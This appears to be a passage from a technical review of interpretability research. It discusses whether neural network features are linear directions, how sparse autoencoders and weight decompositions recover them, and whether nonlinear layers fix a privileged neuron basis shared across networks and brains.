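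Whether a code is local or linear depends on which features we consider. In the shuffled code for coloured shapes, no direction separates circles from squares, but one neuron perfectly represents "red circle or blue square". If any function of the input could count as a feature, every code would be linear for some list of features, and the hypothesis would be trivially true.

Elhage and colleagues therefore want a narrower definition of a feature, and for the toy model they had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes a local code the ideal in the best-known argument for distributed directions. On this view, a network in superposition is a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger network with one feature per neuron.

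### Recovering directions with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to undo the compression. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a common type, which computes

z = TopK(Ex + b_E), x̂ = Dz + b_D.

Here x is an activation vector, no longer a list of features. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The encoder E gives each direction a score, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each chosen direction by its score and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and the bias vectors b_E and b_D to make x̂ as close as possible to x. In the autoencoder that Miller and colleagues use, the dictionary has 65,536 directions and K is 20.

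The pentagon also shows that, without enough sparsity, a sparse autoencoder can learn the correct directions and reconstruct activations perfectly but still report the wrong features. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five correct directions, also uses them to compute the scores, and keeps one feature at a time. If only feature 1 is active, the autoencoder finds it and reconstructs the activation vector exactly. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder then reports feature 2 at strength 0.618, and its reconstruction is still exact, although feature 2 is inactive.

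### Changing a direction to see what happens

Sceptics object that researchers can find a direction for almost anything. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and a researcher labels 1,000 inputs, there is generally a direction that reproduces the labels exactly, even if the labels are random. Testing the direction on new inputs rules out random labels, but a direction can pass this test even if the network never uses the property it tracks. For example, the "red" direction in the local code for coloured shapes would work perfectly on new inputs.

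A better test is to change the activation vector along the direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. In the cat-and-car network, adding 1 to the second neuron raises the cat score by 1 but also lowers the car score by 1. Adding 1 to both neurons raises the cat score without changing the car score. If we want to change one score at a time, the right unit for "cat" is a direction across both neurons.

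Miller and colleagues applied this kind of test to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model released by Google in 2024. They asked it how many pages a boy called Mike writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. Whenever the feature for "Mike" became active, they replaced it with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624. A direction that merely correlated with the name would have been unlikely to produce such a specific change.

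Overlap between features complicates these tests, because raising one feature by δ shifts the linear reading of every other feature by δ times its overlap with the first. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output, assuming that activation vectors are exact sums of features. The part of this limit that comes from the intervention grows with δ²(d − 1)μ, where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared overlap between two of them. If there are more features than dimensions, μ is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), where m is the number of dimensions. For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.375, which the pentagon achieves.

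Miller and colleagues trained four versions of the sparse autoencoder for Gemma, three of them with a penalty on overlap between directions. The version without a penalty had the most overlap, so directions learned from a real model are not automatically as close to perpendicular as they could be. When they swapped the features that represent first names in 3,960 test problems, stronger penalties made the interventions more isolated. The penalties did not significantly change the model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

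Miller and colleagues had modified Gemma, however, so that all its information passed through the sparse autoencoder at the thirteenth of its 26 layers, and had retrained parts of the model to work with that arrangement. Their results show that a language model can run on sparse, nearly perpendicular directions and respond sensibly when someone changes them. They are weaker evidence that Gemma used those directions before it was modified.

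In 2026 the linear representation hypothesis is still a working assumption, and Miller and colleagues call it a central premise of the field. The evidence supports a modest version, that many of the features models use are directions. Showing that all of them are would take much more evidence, since some features may follow curves and sparse autoencoders do not produce one standard dictionary. A successful intervention also does not prove that a direction is the only right one, because in a linear network, changing the activations along a slightly different direction has nearly the same effect.

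## The case that no single basis is correct

Researchers who doubt that a layer has one correct basis hold different views. The most radical is that there is no fact about which units are right, so neurons, learned directions and random rotations are only different ways of writing the same numbers. It is hard to find anyone who defends this for nonlinear networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) come closest. Although they look for "ground truth" mechanisms in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write in a footnote that we would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

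A more moderate view is that several sets of units are right, each for its own purpose. Some defenders of activation-based methods, for example, argue that it is useful to analyse a computation at different levels of abstraction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that different dictionaries can describe curved features equally well.

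Most critics think that correct units exist, but that no set of directions in one layer's activations captures them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which summarise patterns in the data, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use. It assumes that the model has features of the second kind. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether every mechanism can usefully be broken down into directions with specific functions.

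### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq has argued for this last view with an imaginary language model that recognises 1,000 animals but stores them in a space of 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size, furriness or length of tail. Each animal's direction is a sum of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, such as to work out that a furry animal in the room could cause trouble for people with allergies. The circuits that read size may also use it for houses and economies.

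A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Suppose the first axis is size, the second is furriness, and "bear" is the direction (0.8, 0.6). When a bear is present at strength 1, a circuit that reads the bear direction gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, while circuits that read size and furriness get 0.8 and 0.6. A dictionary containing all three directions should therefore give them strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. But adding the directions at those strengths gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activation vector. Halving the strengths fixes the sum, but then each strength is half of what the corresponding circuit reads.

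Using only the animals or only the attributes as units makes some simple circuits look complicated. When the units are animals, a circuit that reads size has small connections to all 1,000 of them, and when the units are attributes, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has connections to all 50.

One objection is that the attributes are the real units, because each animal is a sum of them and the model cannot represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Bushnaq replies that the same reasoning would make neurons the real units, since every direction is a combination of neurons. This is a good reply, but the example is still imaginary. Bushnaq is only guessing that such cases are common, reasoning that nothing forces a model's circuits to share a basis.

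### Why activations alone favour one description

A sparse autoencoder trained on Bushnaq's model would tend to learn dictionary entries for animals rather than attributes, as long as the dictionary has room for them. Representing a bear takes one active entry if "bear" is in the dictionary, and two (up to 50 in the full example) if only attributes are. Some autoencoders penalise the sum of the strengths instead of the number of active entries, but that sum is also lower for the animal (1) than for the attributes (0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4).

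*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the same point with coloured shapes. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four entries will still learn "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", because each input then needs one active entry instead of two.

Adjusting the penalty cannot solve this in general. Two networks could produce identical activations at this layer, but in one the later layers use colour and shape, while in the other they look up a separate fact about each coloured shape. Any method that uses only the activations must give the same answer for both networks, so it will be wrong about at least one.

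Activations also contain structure that the network never uses. In another of the essay's examples, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives the approximation. The other nine independent directions have no effect, but the activations alone don't show which direction the next layer uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a related problem in its title. If a dictionary scores well on a network with random weights, a good score is not evidence that training produced the features.

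### Decomposing the weights

The proposed remedy is to split the weights into simple circuits first, then infer the features from what those circuits read and write.

Suppose that, in the bear example, one output reads the bear direction and another reads size. The weight matrix then has rows (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). It is the sum of two pieces, one that reads "bear" and writes to the first output, and one that reads "size" and writes to the second. This description includes both directions without double counting, because the pieces have to add up to the weights, not to the activation vector.

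The same matrix is also the sum of a piece that reads size and writes (0.8, 1) and a piece that reads furriness and writes (0.6, 0). The method therefore needs a way to choose between decompositions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) required components that add up to the original weights, with each as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used smaller components, each of which is part of a single weight matrix and reads one direction and writes one direction.

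Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, VPD, uses the same kind of piece. For each input, an extra network predicts which pieces matter. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should then have little effect on the output. VPD tests this with random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

This strict test rules out a lookup table, in which every training example has its own component, built to reproduce the right output when all the others are off. Such a table would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails the test because leaving some of the other components on would spoil the output.

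Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that responds to the word "it". When they allowed the method up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas larger sparse dictionaries split their features more finely. They also rewrote one piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

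The decomposition is far from complete. When only the pieces marked as important were switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of pieces marked as unimportant whose removal ruined the output.

Results from later in 2026 suggest that the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* was optimistic in calling the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They then showed a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one taken from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing.

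| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces scored no better than chance for interpretability. Cao and colleagues' method did better, partly because it goes back to the activations. It learns a sparse dictionary of them and ties each piece of the weights to one dictionary entry. The dictionary provides a way to choose between decompositions, but it also reintroduces the preference for sparse descriptions that decomposing weights was meant to avoid. In a second test, removing their method's pieces from Qwen changed the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Those features came from a separate sparse autoencoder, so the test may favour a method with a built-in sparse dictionary.

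*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) includes a variant that uses no data. Such a method cannot misidentify a pattern in the data as a feature, but it uses less information to choose between decompositions.

### One direction with several meanings

Even if researchers found the right directions, ReLU could make the same direction have different effects at different activation values. Suppose a layer has activations a and b, and the next layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and adds them, which gives |a − b|. A small increase in a raises this output when a is greater than b, and lowers it by the same amount when a is less than b.

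Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe ReLU networks in terms of polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space that each correspond to one on-off pattern of the later neurons. Within a polytope, the rest of the network is a single linear map plus a constant, so a given direction always has the same effect. The map changes from one polytope to another, but neighbouring polytopes usually have similar maps because their patterns differ by only one neuron.

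Black and colleagues showed that scale can matter as well as direction. They took the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in an image classifier and multiplied them all by the same number. This kept the direction the same but changed the classifier's output to "cheetah".

Their other experiments had mixed results. As predicted, activations from images of different classes had more polytope boundaries between them, relative to the distance between them, than activations from images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. They also expected that scaling a classifier's activations would change its answer where the scaling crossed many boundaries. Instead, the boundaries were densest about halfway back to the origin, and scaling the activations up changed the answer even where boundaries were sparse.

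Black and colleagues also grouped GPT-2 small's activations by their on-off patterns, and most groups had a single meaning. But so did most of the directions they found by ordinary matrix factorisation, which suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many polytopes. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each block processes it, which makes it harder for meaning to depend on length there. The polytope view describes exactly what a ReLU network computes, but there are far too many polytopes to study one by one, and Black and colleagues say they are not sure the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

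### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some features may not be single directions even within one region. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Moving one day ahead is then a turn of about 51 degrees. Neither axis of the circle's plane has a meaning by itself, and any other pair of axes in that plane would describe the points equally well.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature as multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. The circle meets this definition because a day's position along one axis restricts its position along the other, and most days have a nonzero position on both.

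Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in the nineteenth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along another dimension. To check that the model uses these shapes, they moved activations gradually from the centre of the activations for one value to the centre for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

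However, smooth changes between neighbouring days are weak evidence for a curve. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between neighbours stays at least 0.90 from the centre, so it nearly follows the circle. Monday and Thursday would make a better test, because the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, while the path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

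The linear representation hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of multiples of fixed directions. Bhalla and colleagues generalise it by letting each term of the sum be a point on a curve or surface. A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle with two or three directions that span its plane, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. The five types of autoencoder they trained on Llama's activations mixed the two approaches, and many of the directions were partly redundant. For calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so became active at ten-year intervals, while others carried information about the decade.

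Separate training runs may produce different dictionaries because there are many ways to divide up the same circle. If so, the right unit would be the circle, and the choice of directions to describe it would be a matter of convenience. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks fit their model, and they admit that calling these shapes "manifolds" is partly a hope.

### Doing without coordinates

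A more drastic proposal, coordinate-free interpretability, is that an interpretation should not depend on coordinates at all. It extends the rotation argument for linear networks to any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including changes that bend the space. Bending the space can change the form of ReLU, so the neuron axes are no longer special.

Very few properties of a layer stay the same when any coordinates are allowed. If a layer with 512 neurons passes on only 22 numbers' worth of information, that remains true in any coordinates. So does the overall shape of a set of activation vectors that all lead to the same output, such as whether it forms a line, a circle or a knot. Sparsity depends on the coordinates, since there are always some in which a layer's function looks sparse. The proposal estimated that these coordinate-independent properties would unlock only about half of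 interpretability, and went on to look for restrictions in the data, the random starting weights or the training procedure.

Critics replied that the architecture already restricts the choice of basis, since neurons in a ReLU network can normally only be reordered or rescaled without changing the network's output. Networks with redundant weights are exceptions, and trained networks may be close to these exceptions, because researchers can often delete many weights without much harm. Critics also replied that networks preserve structure in the input. For example, a convolutional layer can scramble the pixels within a small window but cannot mix distant parts of a picture.

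### Comparing explanations without agreed units

The main objection to giving up on a single basis is that we could no longer compare rival explanations. If one researcher explains a layer in terms of animals and another in terms of attributes, each could dismiss the other's account as just a choice of basis.

But researchers can agree on an experiment without agreeing on units. Suppose a model mentions honey when it reads about a bear. One researcher thinks this depends only on size, the first coordinate, and another thinks it depends on the bear direction, with a cut-off of 0.9. They can test this by changing the activation vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0) and running the model. Size is still 0.8, so the first researcher expects the model to keep mentioning honey. The reading along the bear direction falls from 1 to 0.64, so the second expects it to stop.

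Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer. They replaced all four feed-forward layers with each method's version and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. VPD did better for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts. When they trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it still did better on objectives not used in training.

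*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that interventions can also mislead, because changing activations along a direction can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose one neuron tracks bears but has no effect on the output, while a second would affect the output but is normally always zero. If a researcher raises the activations along the diagonal between them, the second neuron becomes active and the output changes. The diagonal looks like a bear feature that the network uses, because it correlates with bears and changing it changes the output. To catch this, the researcher has to test each neuron separately or keep the activations within their normal range.

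Accurate predictions alone cannot identify the right units, because a copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly. An explanation also has to be simpler than the network, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. They are also unsure how strictly to test whether pieces can be removed, and suggest that the answer should depend on which changes researchers want to make and which inputs they care about. This comes close to saying that the right units depend on the researcher's purpose, even though their aim was to find the network's own mechanisms.

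## Whether nonlinear layers fix a basis, and whether separate networks agree on it

The earlier ReLU example rules out only one rotation, by 45 degrees. To find every change of coordinates that a nonlinear layer does allow, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B with

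σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x,

where σ applies the layer's nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If A has such a partner, we can apply A before the function and build B⁻¹ into the next weight matrix, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

### Which changes a layer allows

Two neurons are enough to show which matrices qualify. Let the first row of A be (a, b) and the first row of B be (p, q). The first coordinate of the equation is then

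σ(ax₁ + bx₂) = pσ(x₁) + qσ(x₂),

and differentiating with respect to x₁ gives

aσ′(ax₁ + bx₂) = pσ′(x₁).

The right side doesn't depend on x₂, so the left side can't either. But if a and b are both nonzero, changing x₂ moves ax₁ + bx₂ through every number, so the slope σ′ would have to be the same everywhere, making σ a straight line. Unless σ is a straight line, then, each row of A has only one nonzero entry. These entries lie in different columns because A is invertible. A can therefore reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a number, but it can't mix them. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for any number of neurons, as long as σ is differentiable at all but finitely many points.

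Which multipliers can be factored out of an activation function depends on the function. Any positive number can be factored out of ReLU, so ReLU(2x) equals 2ReLU(x). A negative multiplier fails because it swaps the inputs that ReLU keeps with those it sets to zero.

| Function | Possible multipliers before it | Matching multiplier after it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Any positive number | The same number |
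| tanh | 1 or −1 | The same number |
| x³ | Any nonzero number | Its cube |
| GELU | Only 1 | 1 |

GPT-2's feed-forward blocks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Multiplying a large positive input by a positive number multiplies GELU's output by almost the same number. For example, GELU(4) is 4.00, and twice GELU(2) is 3.91. The match is worse for smaller inputs, since GELU(2) is 1.95 and twice GELU(1) is 1.68.

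With ReLU, the changes that the layer allows determine where the neuron axes are. Doubling the first neuron moves the direction (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points in a different direction, but moves (1, 0) to (2, 0), which points the same way. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if all the allowed changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set lies along a neuron axis. They speculate that this could justify the common practice of interpreting single neurons. The proof doesn't carry over to GELU, because a GELU layer only allows neurons to be reordered, which leaves (1, 1) unchanged. GELU still rules out rotations that mix neurons.

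### Gated layers

Llama, Qwen and many other language models use gated layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function called Swish, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate sum is g and the value sum is u, the activation is Swish(g) × u. For g = 2 and u = 3, this is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

Multiplying the value u by −2 multiplies the activation by −2, which the next matrix can undo exactly. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), any nonzero multiplier works. The gate g can't be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. Doubling g from 2 to 4 multiplies Swish(g) by 2.23, but doubling it from −2 to −4 multiplies Swish(g) by 0.30, so no fixed number in the next layer can compensate for both. The next matrix still can't undo rotations that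 mix neurons, and any reordering has to apply to the gates and values together (*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) gives the proof).

Gated neurons are therefore still separate units, but their signs are arbitrary, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) also describes. A researcher who takes a positive activation to mean "present" and a negative one to mean "absent" is relying on a convention, because a change to the weights could reverse the signs without affecting the network's output.

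Some changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged but still affect training. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with two weights of 2. But the sum of squared weights is 17 for the first and 8 for the second, so a penalty on that sum favours the second. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimizer treats all such versions of a transformer alike. Training can therefore fix a scale that the architecture does not determine.

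### Rotating a trained network

The derivation requires the two sides to agree for every possible input, but a trained network receives only some of them. Rotation may do little damage on real data, or later layers may be able to learn to compensate for it.

Godfrey and colleagues tried this on a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied either a random rotation or a random reordering with positive rescaling to the inputs of one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. The rotation reduced accuracy much more than the reordering and rescaling did.

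Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version of this experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92% accurate. They rotated the first layer's values before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained everything above it, then repeated this for each layer up the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error grew as they went deeper. The error was similar when they left the same layers at random weights and trained only the layers above, so the rotated layers were about as useful as untrained ones. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, though the first few layers were relatively resistant.

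This is good evidence that training adapts a layer's weights to the axes along which ReLU acts, but much weaker evidence that the neurons mean anything by themselves. In the toy network for cats and cars, the values before ReLU are (c + r, c). Rotating them clockwise by 45 degrees gives ((2c + r)/√2, −r/√2), and ReLU sets the second value to zero. A cat at strength 1 then gives the same values as a car at strength 2, so this network fails the test even though its first neuron is polysemantic.

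A network with one feature per neuron also fails, so the test can't distinguish the two codes. Its values (c, r) become ((c + r)/√2, (r − c)/√2), and whenever the cat is stronger than the car, the second value is negative and only the sum survives. Rotating the polysemantic code anticlockwise by 45 degrees would do no harm, because the new values, r/√2 and (2c + r)/√2, are never negative.

Even if a network fails the test, its trained neurons aren't necessarily the only good basis. Brown and colleagues conclude that the basis matters, but that the network doesn't need any particular one.

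### Moving the favoured axes

Bird changed the activation function instead of the activations. Ordinary tanh squashes each neuron's value to between −1 and 1. Bird's version is

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ,

which squashes the activation vector along chosen directions bᵢ. With some corrections, it also works for directions that aren't at right angles and for more directions than neurons.

To find out where the activations lie, Bird takes two of the favoured directions and rotates a cone through the plane containing them. At each angle, Bird measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone, which usually covers directions within about 26 degrees of its axis. Bird then repeats this for every other pair of favoured directions. If activations cluster around the favoured directions, the share peaks whenever the cone points along one of them.

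Bird applied this to autoencoders for handwritten digits and for the CIFAR photographs. In the main example, a layer of 24 neurons had 48 favoured directions, the two ends of 24 tilted axes. No activation function came before this layer, so squashing could not produce clusters directly. Clear peaks appeared only after training. They reached about 90% of the data in some planes, although many planes stayed near zero. In a network with ten neurons, Bird swept the cone around the neuron axes and around random axes, and found almost nothing.

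This outcome follows from symmetry when the favoured directions are a rotation of the neuron axes. The new function is O⁻¹tanh(Ox) for a rotation O, and the weight matrices on either side can absorb O⁻¹ and O, which leaves an ordinary tanh network. Bird chose starting weights and a training procedure with no preferred axes, so the two networks train the same way. The experiment shows that activations cluster at all, and that nothing else in this set-up favours the neurons. An optimizer that adjusts each coordinate separately would break the symmetry, and such optimizers are one suspected cause of the residual stream's special coordinates.

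Other arrangements of the favoured directions gave less consistent results. With one more direction than neurons, evenly spread, activations clustered between the directions in small models and around them in larger ones. With 40 directions in a ten-neuron layer, the activations aligned with the directions, but with 96 directions in a 24-neuron layer, they spread out loosely between them. So the activation function shapes how activations are distributed, but it doesn't always align them with the favoured directions.

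Bird also looked for meaning in the favoured directions. Along one of them, ships and aeroplanes gave negative values and frogs and horses gave positive ones, perhaps because the direction separates sky and water from woodland. But Bird picked these examples by hand. Several directions responded in nearly the same way, and others showed no such pattern.

### Do separate networks learn the same neurons?

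Similar neurons may appear in a different order in two networks, so a fair comparison has to pair the neurons first. Brown and colleagues chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and averaged the result over layers. A score near 1 would mean that the networks were copies of each other apart from the order of their neurons.

When Brown and colleagues made an image classifier up to 32 times wider, the score stayed nearly constant and well below 1, although in theory infinitely wide networks should agree because randomness in the starting weights averages out. At all but the smallest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, so training seems to make neurons in separate networks less alike.

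Averaging the weights of two wide networks can work well even if their neurons don't closely match, because wide networks tolerate noise. In earlier studies, researchers reordered the neurons of one wide CIFAR-10 network, averaged its weights with another's, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. This suggested that separate networks learn similar neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that width also reduces the damage from averaging when researchers don't reorder the neurons, and even when they average a trained network with a random one.

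The researchers made networks agree more by giving them the same early layers. They trained one network, copied its first two blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second from new random weights. This significantly raised the neuron match in two kinds of image classifier. The scores are averages over all layers, so the copied blocks may account for part of the rise. But the researchers could also join the lower part of one network to the upper part of the other with less loss and without reordering anything. That would make sense if much of the disagreement between networks starts near the input and spreads upward.

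Godfrey and colleagues joined networks in a similar way, but without copying any layers. They connected the lower layers of one CIFAR-10 classifier to the upper layers of another and trained only the connection. The original classifiers were about 91% accurate. When the connection could only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, it barely fell. These networks clearly have some neurons similar enough to substitute for each other, but much of what they share does not match neuron by neuron.

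### Comparing neurons with rotated neurons

Other researchers use a random rotation as the baseline. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2024) developed a measure that can compare two networks with different numbers of neurons by splitting a neuron's match among several others. If a layer with two neurons is compared to a layer with three, each neuron in the first accounts for half of the total match and each neuron in the second accounts for a third. Rotating either layer generally changes the score, unlike the scores of the most common similarity measures.

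Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, extended soft-matching distance so that some units can stay unmatched. They compared two image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Rotating one network's activations lowered the match at every depth, whether the comparison included all the units or only the best-matched ones. They also generated the image that most excites each unit. The two images were nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched 10% and clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched 10%.

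This can be true alongside what Brown and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. Suppose ten neurons out of 100 have a perfect counterpart in the other network and the other 90 have none. A rotation spreads those ten over all 100 axes, so the match falls even though most neurons have no counterpart. The drop shows only that neurons match better than random directions do. It would also help to see the same test on untrained networks. They matched better than trained ones in Brown and colleagues' experiments, so rotation might lower their match too, in which case training wouldn't explain the drop.

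Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether shared axes help a network perform better. They trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs while either matching or avoiding the neurons of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. But the matching score depends on a layer's overall content as well as its axes, so a network that avoids the reference may have to avoid useful information too. A better control would be to train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference layer, which has the same content on different axes.

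### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For every neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

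Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (just over 1%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These shares are low for models with the same architecture and training data, although Gurnee and colleagues admit that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary.

The neurons that passed are unusual. They mostly stay off but occasionally fire strongly, and they tend to have large weights. Usually they also have a clear interpretation. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, one fires in medical texts, and one makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. The inputs to the remaining neurons mostly follow a bell curve, which is what we would expect if many unrelated things each contributed a little. (Zhou and Klindt test more directly whether selective neurons are the ones that recur across systems.)

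A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions. At least a small part of the neuron basis therefore seems to be reproducible and to matter, but these results don't establish that for the whole basis.

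### Matching brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem, and most of their comparisons can't detect axes. A common method predicts each brain response from a weighted sum of a model's neurons. If the weights are unrestricted, rotating the model's activations makes no difference, because the weights can undo the rotation. Prince et al. (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, found that typical scores of this kind did not distinguish aligned from misaligned axes for responses to faces and scenes. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes one-to-one matching of units as a particularly strict alternative.

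Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used methods that are sensitive to axes and found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, which fits the argument that saving energy can favour particular axes. Theirs is the widest claim of agreement so far, but "consistent" can mean anything from slightly better than a rotation to nearly identical.

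Brain scans measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. Kapoor and colleagues matched voxels between two people who had looked at the same photographs. For one pair of visual areas, leaving out the 29% of voxels that matched worst raised the share matched to the correct area from 88% to 97%. Matching voxels is useful for comparing the layout of two brains, but it can't show that their individual neurons agree.

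### When neurons have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions two networks must have the same neurons. Their argument for ReLU starts from the function's sharp bend at zero. If the next layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), its output has creases along the lines x = 0 and y = 0. If another network applies ReLU along axes tilted by 45 degrees, its creases run along the diagonals. Stretching, rotating or shifting the outputs can't move a crease to different inputs.

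Suppose an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's values into the other's, both before ReLU and at the next layer. The creases, where a ReLU switches on or off, must then occur at the same inputs in both networks, so each neuron has a counterpart in the other network that differs only by a multiplier.

The theorem applies only to neurons whose input to ReLU is positive for some data and negative for other data, and whose output the next layer uses. The cat-and-car network shows why the first condition is needed. Linear maps connect the codes (c + r, c) and (c, r) both before and after ReLU, but their neurons don't match. The theorem doesn't cover these codes because their values are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

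Harder tasks require a network to use more neurons. If no network can solve a task using fewer than 300 neurons in a layer of 400, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% of the neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for sufficiently minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, a linear match at the last layer implies a linear match at the earlier layers. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable.

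Real networks have not converged nearly that far. This may be because they are much larger than they need to be, so many different sets of neurons would work, or because the affine match between them isn't exact. Godfrey and colleagues' unrestricted connections preserved accuracy, but a network can give the right answer without reproducing every activation. Yamins and Nayebi have versions of their theorem for approximate matches, which would be worth testing against the low rates that Gurnee and colleagues measured.

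### What would settle the matter

Whether separate networks agree on their neuron axes depends partly on how much agreement is enough, so the most useful experiment would measure how much of a network's performance relies on neurons that recur in other networks.

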